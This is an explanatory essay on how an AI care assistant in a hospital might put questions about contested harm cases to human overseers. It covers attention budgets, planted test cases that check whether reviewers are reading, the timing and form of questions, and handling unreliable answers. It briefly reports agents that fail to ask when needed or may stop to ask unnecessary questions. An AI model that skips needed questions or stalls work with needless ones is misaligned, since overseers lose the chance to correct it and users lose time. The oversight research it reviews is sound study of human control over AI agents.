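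When a patient is admitted, the care assistant could show the overseer its plan for passing on information, including the patient's request to hear no bad news before surgery. The overseer might notice that the plan makes no exception for news that a relative is dying, and could ask the patient about it while there is still time. That one question would replace several hurried ones on the day of the operation.

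An answer about a class of actions can save more attention than an answer about one plan. When Yang and colleagues reran their tasks with the rules stated, the three agents proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs. But people may not write good rules themselves. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. The participants' rules blocked less overreach than approving each action or using automated review.

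These results are compatible, because Yang and colleagues supplied rules without gaps, while Yan's participants had to think of everything in advance. An assistant that can find ambiguous cases could look for the gaps itself. If it found that the existing rules don't cover consent in case A, it could ask for a rule then, so the hospital wouldn't have to write a complete policy beforehand.

The assistant should not infer a general rule from repeated approvals. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, and they warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue instead of a stable preference. They also recommend distinguishing rejection of one action from rejection of a whole approach. If a nurse approves ten delays in passing on news, the assistant should ask whether such delays are acceptable in general, and under what conditions, before it stops asking about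 each one.

When individual cases need review, the assistant can group similar ones. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend letting people review related actions together. An overseer who sees five cases of withheld news side by side can read the background once and concentrate on the differences. But the overseer might read two and give all five the same answer, so each case should still require its own verdict.

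### Using planted cases to measure attention

Mitchell and colleagues also recommend *canaries*, known errors that an organisation plants among real requests to see whether the overseer catches them. Anthropic's experiment did this by changing only the text of the prompt, so nothing dangerous could run if a tester approved it. A hospital could do the same with invented patients, as long as nobody can act on the answers and the assistant doesn't learn from them.

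Planted cases need answers that everyone accepts. An act with all three features, such as secretly giving a patient a harmful drug, would work. Case A would be unsuitable because an overseer might reach an unexpected answer through careful thought. Planted cases can therefore show whether overseers are reading, but not whether they are judging contested cases well.

Planted cases also take up some of the attention they are meant to measure, and a small number gives only a rough estimate of the detection rate. If an overseer catches 10 of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 73%. A hospital would have to combine results across staff to learn how detection changes over a shift. Combining results is also fairer to the staff, since Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that managers could use it to judge performance.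 People may also learn to spot planted cases, which would raise their scores without making them more attentive to real ones. Mitchell and colleagues suggest responding to missed cases with a break, a change of task or retraining.

### When in a task to ask

A good question can still come too late. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, using 84 variants of tasks from three benchmarks, each with some necessary information removed. They supplied the missing information after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the agent's expected number of actions, and compared the results with runs in which the agent had it from the start or never got it. In all, they did more than 6,000 runs with four models. The agents couldn't ask for the information, so the experiment measures how much an answer helps at each point, not how well agents choose their questions.

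The results were clearest for short tasks that use online tools. The numbers below show the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds when the agent lacks either the goal (what it should produce) or an input (such as which data to use).

| When the information arrived | Goal missing | Input missing |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| After 10% of the task | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| After 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
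| After 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| After 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| After 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

Clarifying the goal within the first tenth of the task recovered nearly all of the lost performance, but most of that benefit was gone by 30% of the way through. Clarifying an input helped less, but still helped slightly at the halfway point. Gulati and colleagues' results don't support, in general, their conclusion that an answer after the midpoint is worse than none. On software repair tasks, clarifying the goal 90% of the way through still raised success from 0.46 to 0.71. On simulated office tasks, agents succeeded so rarely that the timing of goal information made no reliable difference.

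In another 300 sessions on those office tasks, three models could ask questions at any point. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average at the halfway point, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. These are no longer the newest models, but giving a model a tool for asking questions is evidently not enough to make it ask when it should. Scale AI also found that several coding agents with such tools struggled to choose when to ask for help.

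Data from real use look somewhat better. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, analyses 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions. The agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex ones it asked in 16.4% of turns, while people interrupted it in 7.1%, according to the software company Cosmic. Anthropic also sorted the reasons why the agent stopped:

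| Reason for stopping | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before an action | 11% |

Most of these stops concern how to do the job, and none of the listed reasons is specifically about harm. Claude itself sorted the stops by reason. Anthropic also cautions that the agent may be stopping at the wrong moments or asking unnecessary questions. It is a good sign that the agent asks more often on harder tasks, but this doesn't show that it would stop for a case like A.

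These experiments suggest that, before treatment begins, the care assistant should ask what the patient and the hospital want. Questions about facts that affect only one step can wait a little longer. The tasks in the experiments were not moral decisions, however, and a late answer can still prevent an irreversible act. But an answer about the patient's last goodbye may be useless once surgery has begun.

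### Sharing one overseer among several agents

A ward might have several assistants and one nurse who can answer them only between other duties. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, study how to divide a person's attention in this situation. In their model, each agent lacks one piece of information. In each period it can search existing records, do work that doesn't depend on the answer, or wait, with or without a question pending. The person is available with a fixed probability and answers at most one question per period. The aim is to minimize the total penalty from delays, searches, interruptions and answers.

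An agent with other work to do can be right to ask sooner, because it can keep working while the person answers. In one example, adding one unit of other work raises from 50% to 75% the chance that an agent following the best policy for its situation uses the person's time. Letting agents withdraw questions after finding the answer themselves can also lead them to ask more often while reducing the total burden. The number of questions is therefore a poor measure of how well agents use human attention.

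The right order to answer questions in also depends on which others are waiting. Suppose task A is urgent but its answer is probably in the records, task B is less urgent and its answer is probably not there, and only the person can settle task C. If only A and B are waiting, the person should answer A first. If C is waiting too, the person should answer B first while A's agent searches the records, because a successful search leaves the person free to answer C. Scoring each task separately therefore can't produce the right order in both situations.

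Wang and colleagues therefore estimate how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. If only the person can answer two questions and is available half the time, the second waits two extra periods on average, and the policy counts that delay as a cost. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, its cost averaged 0.07% above the lowest possible. It cost 18% less than always asking about the most urgent task, 31% less than asking in random order, and 29% less than searching once before asking. Its advantage over a version that ignored the delays between tasks was only 1.1% in these cases but reached 12.1% with 48 tasks.

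They also tried the policy with language model agents that chose suppliers. When the person was rarely available and searching was costly, the policy saved 11.2% compared with the version that ignored those delays, though the saving varied widely across the ten trials in that setting. When searching was costly but the person was always available, there was no difference.

In the model, every answer is correct, however many the person has already given, so fatigue is left out. A hospital could partly correct for this by raising the penalty for requesting each answer as the shift goes on. The hospital would also need records that can settle a moral question. The consent form won't resolve case A, but an earlier ruling by the hospital's ethics committee might.

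### Setting a budget and noticing when it is wrong

A hospital could set the budget for its overseers in five steps:

1. Plant settled cases at different points in the shift and find out after how many questions detection starts to fall.
2. Set the limit below that number.
3. Reserve part of the budget for planted cases and for random checks of what the screen passed.
4. Spend the rest on the contested cases with the highest net value of information, and ask about a plan or a rule where one answer can replace many.
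5. Decide in advance what happens when the budget runs out. Reversible decisions can wait for the next shift, while urgent irreversible ones should go to a second overseer.

Suppose detection stays reliable for 20 questions a shift. If two of those are planted cases and three are random checks, 15 are real questions, which makes 45 a day over three shifts. At that rate, the 1,022 questions in the earlier example with ten yes-or-no features would take 23 days. The 720,000 questions in the guarantee for ten dimensions would take about 44 years.

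The limit on questions is probably too high if overseers miss more planted cases late in the shift, or if they spend less time on each question while their approval rate stays the same. Overseers who switch the questions off are in effect lowering the limit. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for a falling rate of disagreement with the agent, and for reviewers who stop requesting more information when the stakes rise.

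The limit is probably too low if random checks keep finding contested cases that the screen passed, or if staff often have to correct the assistant after it acts. Another sign is that questions pile up unanswered until the decision has passed.

None of these signs is reliable alone. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an interview study of people who work with AI agents, found no single behaviour that consistently showed whether oversight was effective. In the February data, experienced Claude Code users approved all actions automatically in more than 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users, but this doesn't necessarily mean they took less care. They also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, so some of them had probably moved from approving each step to watching the work as a whole.

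If overseers miss planted cases and random checks also find contested cases that the assistant never asked about, changing the limit on the number of questions won't fix both problems. The hospital then needs more overseers, or it has to let the assistant make fewer kinds of decisions.

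## Choosing the form of the question and learning from the answer

The ward can ask only 15 real questions a shift, so it needs to learn as much as possible from each answer, and how much it learns depends partly on the form of the question. To learn about consent, the care assistant could describe case A to a nurse and ask whether holding back the bad news is harm. It could also ask, "Can an act harm someone who agreed to it?" The same answer to either question rules out the same definitions. The question about the rule takes seconds to read and needs no patient, but it works only if the nurse can state the rule behind their judgements, and people often can't.

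| Form of question | What an answer reveals | Cost to the overseer | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict on a real case | Which definitions fit this case | Reading the notes, often in a hurry | The overseer may react to a detail that the assistant's description lacks |
| Verdict on an invented case | The same, for a case the assistant chose | Imagining the situation | People may judge a story differently from a real patient |
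| Comparison of two cases | Which case is worse | Reading both | Both cases may be harm, or neither |
| Ranking of several cases | Their order and, with a cut-off line, a verdict on each | Reading and sorting them all | It puts very different harms on one scale |
| Question about one feature | Whether the feature matters in general | A few seconds, for someone who knows the rule | People may state a rule they don't follow |
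| Request for reasons | Which feature decided a verdict | Putting a judgement into words | The stated reason may not be the real one |

### Verdicts on invented cases

An assistant that asks only about real cases has to wait for them, and the ones it most needs to ask about may come up too late. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, introduced a way to ask about synthesised behaviour before the agent acts:

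1. Record random behaviour in a training environment, and train a model that estimates how likely any sequence of events is.
2. Use the model to construct new sequences that nobody has carried out.
3. Ask the user to label each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and train several networks to predict the labels.
4. Repeat until the user is satisfied with the predictions, and only then let the agent act.

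The program constructs sequences for four purposes. It looks for the sequence on which the networks disagree most, the one they rate highest, the one they rate lowest, and the one least like anything the user has labelled. The highest-rated sequence can expose bad behaviour that the networks mistake for good. For each purpose, the program maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where J(τ) measures how well the sequence τ serves the purpose, p(τ) is its likelihood under the model, and λ sets the penalty for being unrealistic.

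Three of these purposes don't depend on disagreement between definitions, so they still help when every remaining definition is wrong. The assistant that had narrowed harm down to "worse off and uninformed" had no rival definition left, so no disagreement prompted it to ask about the patient who was about to lose the use of a leg. It might still have found that case by looking for acts unlike any it had asked about.

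In the main test, a simulated agent had to reach a goal and avoid a trap. It trained in the corner near the goal, then started in the opposite corner, near the trap, once training was over. When users labelled only ordinary behaviour from the training environment, the networks recognised no unsafe states, and the agent failed 75% of the time. When users labelled invented behaviour, the networks recognised every unsafe state, and the agent never entered one.

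The gap is probably larger than usual, because the researchers had set up the training environment so that ordinary behaviour would rarely reach the trap. The users were also programs, which can label a bizarre situation as easily as a normal one. In the navigation task, Reddy and colleagues had to drop the penalty for unrealistic sequences, but in a driving game the strictest realism worked best. A hospital could keep its invented cases believable by taking a real case from its notes and changing one feature, such as whether the patient had agreed.

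### Comparisons and rankings

Comparisons are awkward for definitions that only give a yes or no. Suppose the nurse says case A is worse than case B. Both i and the pair w and i predict this answer, because under them only A is harm. But the answer doesn't rule out the other five definitions, under which both cases are harm or neither is, because the nurse could still find one worse than the other. Comparisons are more useful for features that come in degrees, such as how long a delay lasts. It also helps to ask how much worse one case is. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) reports that graded comparisons outperform a strict choice between two options.

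A ranking can hold much more information. If the overseer puts four cases in order and marks where harm begins, there are 120 possible answers, so each answer can hold up to 6.9 bits. In *Beyond Labels*, Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured what this saves in a task where a program learns which words have positive connotations. They simulated the answers from existing human ratings and timed real people answering each kind of question. The table shows what the program needed to reach 75% accuracy. Each total time is the product of the two columns before it.

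| Question | Number needed | Seconds per answer | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 1,310 | 4.4 | 95 minutes |
| Pick the most positive or negative of four words, and label it | 468 | 6.5 | 51 minutes |
| Rank four words and mark where the positive ones end | 191 | 17.3 | 55 minutes |

Ranking reduced the number of questions by 85% but the time by only 42%. Picking one word out of four was slightly faster overall than ranking. The format that gave the most information per second was a ranking of ten words, and when Martín-Urcelay and colleagues chose it, total time fell by more than 57%.

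Hospital cases take minutes to read, so these proportions would change. If the same numbers of questions were needed and reading took up nearly all the time, ranking would clearly be fastest, because it would require reading 764 cases, compared with 1,310 for single verdicts and 1,872 for picking one of four. But the words could be ranked on a single scale from negative to positive, and there may be no natural order between a missed farewell and a week of tiredness.

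### Questions about features and reasons

*Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2012) says a robot can ask for a label, a demonstration, or information about a feature. According to Georgia Tech, 72% of the study's participants called the feature questions the smartest. These questions also seem to save effort. *Learning Perceptual Concepts by Bootstrapping from Human Queries* (2021) reports that three simple questions, such as whether a concept concerns a single object, considerably sped up learning for all nine concepts in its tests.

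Consent is harder to ask about. A nurse might answer yes to "Does consent matter here?" because consent makes an injury less serious, without believing that harm requires a lack of it. The assistant would then drop w, i, and the pair w and i, one of which may be right. It is safer to ask about the rule and then about case A. If the two answers conflict, the nurse isn't applying the rule they stated.

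The asker also has to identify which feature is in doubt. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker and colleagues do this by measuring how much each feature varies across a person's demonstrations. Someone teaching a robot to carry coffee might keep the cup upright every time but pass a laptop at very different distances. Either the distance doesn't matter to them or they weren't thinking about it. Some features vary more than others anyway, so the robot compares the variation with that in simulations where a demonstrator does or doesn't pay attention to the feature. A language model first removes features that most people would consider irrelevant. The robot then says, for example, that it is uncertain about the distance to the laptop, and asks for new demonstrations that take the distance into account.

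Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm. On a scale from 0 to 1, the quality of the learned goal rose by 0.021 when the robot named the feature. It fell by 0.018 when the robot gave no guidance and by 0.016 when people first watched it attempt the task. Much of the gain came from how the robot used the new demonstrations. It relied on them mainly for the feature it had named, and without this weighting the score fell by 0.017 even with the explanation. When the researchers applied the weighting to all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer statistically significant. The explanations did not make the task feel like less work, and only five of the twelve people preferred them. The care assistant could use the same weighting. If it asks a nurse to think about consent, it would rely on the answer mainly for what it shows about consent, because the answer is weak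 evidence about everything else.

Demonstrations are tiring to give, and nobody should demonstrate harm. A follow-up paper, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), replaced them with comparisons. The robot keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, treats the neglected ones as unknown, and assumes the irrelevant ones don't matter. Its questions then tend to compare two movements that differ in a neglected feature, and the robot can name that feature. In simulation, targeting the questions this way without naming the feature beat the standard method by 13.0% on average after five questions and by 30.8% in the best case. In a study with 12 people, targeting the questions and naming the feature each improved the result, and naming the feature also made the questions easier to answer.

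In simulations with one neglected feature, naming that feature improved results for only the first few questions. Results then declined because the answers gave no information about how to balance it against the other features. One participant wasn't sure how much to prioritise the named feature. In Case A, the assistant has to weigh the patient's agreement against her lost goodbye, so after a few narrow questions about consent it should go back to asking about whole cases.

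Asking people for their reasons is another way to find out which feature decided their answer. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, trained a program to prefer picking up the larger of two cubes. In training the larger cube was always red, so the program could have learned to choose by either size or colour. It judged 98% of familiar pairs correctly, but 54% after the researchers swapped the colours. Adding a second task, in which the larger cube was blue, raised this to 60%. With the reason "the cube is larger" attached to each answer, accuracy rose to 82%. The method splits its representation of each behaviour into a part that matches the reason and a remainder, and trains the program to base its preference on the matching part.

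In that test, reasons for only a quarter of the answers were enough to reach 78%, so an overseer wouldn't have to explain every verdict. But a program supplied the reasons, and they were always true. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that reasons from people may be unreliable or costly to collect. A nurse, for example, may decide by instinct and find a justification afterwards.

Even so, a reason can reveal a feature the assistant has never considered. If the nurse says case A is harm "because she can never get that goodbye back", the assistant learns that reversibility may matter, although none of its seven definitions mentions it. It can then add definitions that include this feature and check them against the earlier answers. The best time to ask for a reason is probably when a verdict contradicts most of the definitions.

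### Learning from an answer that may be wrong

So far, the assistant has discarded every definition that an answer contradicts. This is risky if overseers make mistakes. If one answer in ten is wrong, the true definition has a 35% chance of surviving ten answers, and once it is discarded, no later answer can restore it.

The alternative is to lower the weight of a definition that predicted a different answer. If the overseer is wrong with probability e, the assistant multiplies the weight of each definition that predicted the answer by 1 − e and the weight of every other definition by e, then rescales the weights to add up to one. If e is 10% and the overseer answers "harm" in case A, the three definitions that predicted this answer end up with 29% each and the other four with 3% each. The overseer can still reverse this later. This method takes more questions, because an answer that is wrong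 one time in ten carries at most 0.53 bits instead of one.

Mistakes are also more likely when the options are nearly equal. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) uses a common formula in which the probability of a choice is proportional to exp(βr), where r is how well the choice fits what the person wants and β is the person's reliability. Answers are random at β = 0. At β = 2, an overseer comparing two cases correctly picks the worse one 88% of the time if they differ by one unit of harm, but only 55% of the time if they differ by a tenth of a unit. The assistant should therefore change its weights very little after an answer about two nearly equal cases. The same formula covers demonstrations and corrections, so the assistant can combine answers to different kinds of question.

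A system can also keep striking out definitions, but more cautiously. In *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collect answers in batches, usually of ten. They choose an allowance for false answers, such as 20%, and remove a definition only if it disagrees with more than that share of a batch. At 20%, a definition survives a batch of ten if it agrees with at least eight answers. The true definition always survives if no batch contains more false answers than the allowance.

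Xie and colleagues tested this on simulated robots, with programs in place of people. On a walking task, where an agent using the true reward scored 473, the method scored 459 with no false answers and 417 with 30% false answers. An established method scored 444 and 277, respectively. The researchers set the allowance here equal to the actual share of false answers, which a hospital wouldn't know. In a separate test with 20% false answers, an allowance of 30% worked about as well as the correct one, while an allowance of zero did much worse.

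Even allowing for errors at the overseer's correct average rate may not be enough. If an overseer gets 20% of answers wrong at random, 32% of batches will contain more than two errors, which would eliminate the true definition. An allowance of 50% reduces this to 0.6%, but a wrong definition can then be kept if it matches only half the answers. None of these methods corrects for an overseer who makes the same mistake every time, because a wrong definition will fit those answers perfectly.

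Tolerating errors also makes it harder to notice that the right definition is missing. An assistant that only lowers definitions' weights always has a leading definition, so it never gets the warning of an empty version space. In the reversibility example, the fourth answer contradicted the last remaining definition. With an error rate of 10%, there is a 34% chance of at least one wrong answer in four, so the assistant could easily dismiss that answer, the most informative one, as a mistake. Before it does, it should ask the overseer to confirm the verdict and give a reason.

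### How far one verdict should reach

The next patient will not be exactly like the one in case A, so the assistant has to decide which other cases a verdict covers. Courts have the same problem with precedents. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) describes two models by the philosopher John Horty in which past decisions settle some new cases and leave others open. In the *result model*, a decision settles a new case only if the new case is at least as strong for the side that won. In the *reason model*, the judge also gives a reason, and the decision settles later cases where that reason applies, unless they have opposing considerations that the earlier case lacked.

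Suppose the overseer calls case A harm and gives no reason. The verdict also applies to a patient in the same position who never agreed to the delay, because the case for calling that harm is stronger. It leaves case B open, since nobody withheld information there. If the overseer had explained that A was harm because the patient ended up worse off, B would be harm too. If the overseer calls A harmless, B is also harmless, because the case for harm is weaker in B.

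Without reasons, these results are the same as those the assistant gets from its seven definitions, but precedents don't require a list of definitions. The assistant can also use precedents to decide when to ask, since it needs to ask whenever past decisions leave a case open. This is more precise than treating any similar case as covered. If a six-hour delay was harm, a seven-hour delay in otherwise identical circumstances is harm too, but a five-hour delay is still open, even though it is just as similar to the six-hour delay.

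### Storing a verdict as a precedent or a rule

A hospital could record each verdict with the facts the overseer saw, the reason, the date and the overseer's name. The name matters because a verdict's authority depends on who gave it. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) explains that a precedent can bind a court only if it comes from a court with authority over that court. A precedent can lose its force if a court with the power to overrule it does so, or if the judges who set it ignored an earlier decision that bound them. Similarly, a ruling by the hospital's ethics committee should override one nurse's answer on a night shift, and the assistant should mark the nurse's answer as overruled instead of averaging the two.

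Precedents are more useful when each one settles a single issue. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021) recommends this approach and finds that no issue in its model of one area of law depends on more than five factors, so 32 precedents are enough to settle any one issue. Settling every combination of ten yes-or-no features would take 1,024 precedents. If five of those features determine whether consent was valid and the other five determine how bad the outcome was, 64 precedents settle the two issues and four more settle how they combine. Case A would fall under valid consent if the doubt is about how much the patient agreed to. These 68 precedents are no longer enough if the issues can't be separated, for example because a more serious outcome calls for more explicit consent.

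Once several precedents agree, the assistant can propose an amendment to the written rules, such as "Staff may hold back bad news at a patient's request, unless the delay would make the patient lose something irreplaceable." *A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models* (2021) calls a question about a whole range of cases a *region query*, and asking the overseer to approve this rule is an example. A mistaken answer affects every case in the range, so the assistant should first check the proposed rule against all the stored precedents and show the overseer some cases whose verdict it would change. It should also keep the precedents after the overseer approves the rule, because people will disagree about what "irreplaceable" means.

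### Testing the revised definition

The hospital should test a revised definition on contested cases that played no part in the revision. Testing on familiar cases is not enough, because the program that scored 98% before the colour swap scored only 54% after it. Good test cases separate features that usually occur together, or are cases where the old and revised definitions give different results. The overseer should decide each case before seeing the assistant's prediction.

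If the definition gets 20 such cases right, its error rate on them could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 5% takes 59 correct predictions, which is a little over a day's questions for the ward. If one in ten of the overseer's answers is wrong, even a perfect definition will fail to match about six of the 59 answers, so a second person should review each mismatch before anyone changes the definition again. A case that leads to another change can't be used to test the next version, which needs new cases. Until a version passes, the assistant should keep asking about the cases that the revision affects.

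## When the overseer does not know the answer

When an overseer's verdict on a test case differs from the one a revised definition implies, a second person can find out which is mistaken if somebody knows the answer. In the hardest cases, perhaps nobody does. A nurse who says that case A is no harm may not know that the bad news is about the patient's dying father, may have clicked without reading, or may have no settled view and say the opposite tomorrow. Or the nurse may be sure, while the nurse on the next shift is just as sure that it is harm. The assistant receives the same answer, "no harm", in all four situations, but each needs a different response.

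| The overseer | How a hospital could tell | What may help |
|---|---|---|
| Lacks facts | The answer changes when the description is fuller | Supplying the facts first |
| Answers carelessly | They miss planted cases with obvious answers | Fewer questions, more breaks |
| Has no settled view | They catch the planted cases but contradict themselves on contested ones | An "I don't know" option, asking again, time |
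| Belongs to a group that disagrees | Each person is consistent, but they differ from one another | A panel that records its split |

These signs can mislead. Two nurses may seem to disagree about case A only because one takes "harm" to mean injury and the other takes it to mean any serious loss. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that asking the same question again won't reveal this, because each person applies their own meaning consistently. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings.) The hospital would have to ask the nurses what they mean by "harm".

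### Contested cases are often hard for people too

A good method for finding contested cases can make this problem worse, though perhaps not at first. Case A splits the seven definitions because the assistant knows so little, and a nurse with a firm view about consent could settle it at once. But in the earlier example with a single cut-off, each question halves the uncertain range, so later questions fall closer to the overseer's own cut-off, where the overseer is probably least sure.

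Some of the best evidence on how much people waver comes from studies of kidney allocation. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two invented patients should get the only available kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, rearranged to make them harder to recognise. In one of these pairs, the first patient would gain 25 years of life and had two elderly dependants. The second would gain 20 years and had one elderly dependant, but had waited two years longer and would be able to work more.

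One study included 19 people and another included 52. *Response instability* is how often a person changes their answer when asked about the same case again, measured here as the share of answers that differed from the person's usual choice. In the larger study, it was 1% or less for pairs on which nearly everyone agreed and 12% to 14% for the three controversial pairs. Only five of the 52 people gave the same answer every time to every repeated pair.

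People don't seem to give inconsistent answers because they are rushing. On the controversial pairs, they took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice. A window also asked them to confirm each choice, and they went back less than 2% of the time, so a confirmation prompt on the ward probably wouldn't help much. Among the controversial pairs, people were least consistent when a simple model of their priorities rated the two patients almost equally. Boerstler and colleagues note that these answers are also the most informative about where a person draws the line.

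Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a similar study with many more people. They analysed 404 participants who gave valid answers in at least three of up to five sessions. Average instability was between 6% and 20%, and it was lowest for pairs in which seven of the eight features favoured the same patient.

They also trained models to predict people's choices. With a separate model for each person, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and apparent priorities both shifted than for people who were steady in both. With one language model trained on everybody's answers, the gap was 5 points. Part of this gap is unavoidable, because if someone departs from their own view 15% of the time, a model that had learned the view perfectly would still get about 15% of their answers wrong.

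Both studies used laypeople with nothing at stake and lasted only about two weeks. Nurses who make such decisions for a living might be more consistent from day to day, but over several years their views would have more time to change.

### What an unreliable answer is worth

The earlier calculation assumed that the overseer is always right. Suppose instead that they are wrong with probability e, whichever answer is correct. As before, acting gains 2 if harmless and loses 10 if harmful, and refraining is worth 0.

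In case A, the assistant refrains unless it hears "no harm". That answer is correct with probability 4/7 × (1 − e), which gains 2, and false with probability 3/7 × e, which loses 10:

value of asking about A = (4/7)(1 − e) × 2 − (3/7)e × 10 = (8 − 38e)/7

In case B, the assistant would act without asking, for an expected value of 2/7, so this has to come off:

value of asking about B = (6/7)(1 − e) × 2 − (1/7)e × 10 − 2/7 = (10 − 22e)/7

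| Chance that the overseer is wrong | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.14 | 1.43 |
| 5% | 0.87 | 1.27 |
| 10% | 0.60 | 1.11 |
| 15% | 0.33 | 0.96 |
| 20% | 0.06 | 0.80 |
| 30% | 0 | 0.49 |

Asking about A becomes useless when e exceeds 8/38, or about 21%. The chance of harm is then above one in six even after a "no harm" answer, so the assistant would refrain whatever it heard. Asking about B stays useful until e reaches 10/22, or about 45%, because false answers do less damage there. In case A, a false "no harm" leads the assistant into a loss of 10 that it would otherwise have avoided. In case B, the assistant was going to act anyway, so a false "no harm" changes nothing, and a false "harm" only forfeits a gain of 2. If asking also carries a penalty of 0.5, the limits fall to about 12% for A and 30% for B.

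The kidney figures measure how often people change their answers, which is different from the error rate e. A nurse who has misunderstood the hospital's policy on consent may give the same wrong answer every time. A nurse who learns something new may change their answer and be right the second time. One who thinks two options are equally good can alternate between them without making a mistake. The two rates can match only if the person has a fixed, correct view and slips at random. Even then, whether they match depends on how changes are counted. At an error rate of 15%, two separate answers to the same question would differ 25.5% of the time.

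An average can also hide large differences between people. If half the nurses are wrong 5% of the time and half are wrong 25% of the time, the average is 15%. A question about case A is worth 0.87 if it goes to a nurse in the more reliable half and nothing if it goes to a nurse in the other half. The hospital probably couldn't know in advance which nurses were more reliable. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the variation in how consistently people rated harm.

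### Whether choosing the questions still pays

Unsteady answers also affect the choice of the next question. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, simulated people who compared cases by weighing several features, and asked each up to 50 questions. They tested random questions against two active methods, one that asked about the pair of cases closest to a tie and a Bayesian one that used the mutual-information score BALD.

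The Bayesian method still learned faster than random questioning when the simulated people made mistakes mainly on close calls, even with a lot of noise. But when the weights themselves varied from one question to the next, active selection had little or no advantage unless the variation was small.

A lasting change in the person's view did more damage. With five features, the Bayesian method was, on average, ahead of random questions again within about 20 questions of the change. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both active methods often did no better than random questions or did worse. After the change, an active method still bases its questions on a view the person has dropped.

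Active selection also lost most of its advantage when the learner assumed the wrong form of preference, for example when it assumed a weighted sum but the simulated person followed if-then rules or used several features the learner couldn't see.

Real people seem to change how they weigh things. Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions. In the larger study, two models of the same person agreed on 80% of possible pairs, and models of different people agreed on 73%. Models trained on answers from a fixed rule agreed on 89%, so limited data explains only some of the disagreement.

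The simulated changes were abrupt and sometimes total, so this doesn't prove that active selection would fail on a ward. A reasonable precaution is to give older answers less weight, as Keswani and colleagues suggest, and to include some questions chosen at random, regardless of the overseer's earlier answers.

### Letting overseers say "I don't know"

If an overseer can answer only "harm" or "no harm", the answer won't show any hesitation. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked two groups which patient in each of 15 pairs should get a kidney. One group of 60 had to choose a patient, and the less popular patients got 17% of the votes. The other group of 62 could also flip a coin, and did so 30% of the time. Without the coin flips, the less popular patients got 11% of that group's votes. If each flip counts as half a vote for each patient, they got 23%. Neither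 figure matches the 17%, so an assistant can't treat "I don't know" as a missing answer or as a tie.

Letting people flip a coin instead of choosing can change the verdict. When two patients differed only in that one had three drinks a week and the other four, people who had to choose overwhelmingly favoured the lighter drinker, but most flipped a coin when they could. A system trained on the forced choices would have learned a firm rule against people who drink slightly more.

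People who are forced to answer may also use a tie-breaker. Several people interviewed for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) settled difficult kidney allocation decisions by using one prominent feature, such as the years of life a patient would gain. A nurse who is stuck on case A might similarly decide based on whether the patient agreed. The assistant would then mistake the nurse's tie-breaker for a ruling about consent.

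Letting an overseer say "I don't know" can make asking them much more valuable. Suppose an overseer is certain and correct in 70% of cases and has no idea in the other 30%. If they have to guess, they are wrong 15% of the time overall, and asking about case A is worth 0.33. If they can say that they don't know, every "no harm" is reliable, and asking is worth 0.7 × 8/7, or 0.80. For case B the gain is much smaller, from 0.96 to 1.00. The calculation assumes that people know when they are guessing, which is optimistic.

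Some people may answer "I don't know" to save effort or to avoid responsibility. McElfresh and colleagues cite research on people who don't want to "play god" in moral decisions. They also found that no single explanation of indecision fitted everyone. The assistant should therefore ask why the overseer answered "I don't know". If the overseer needs more information, the assistant can look for it. If the options seem equally good, either is acceptable, at least to that overseer. If the overseer doesn't want to decide alone, the case should go to someone else.

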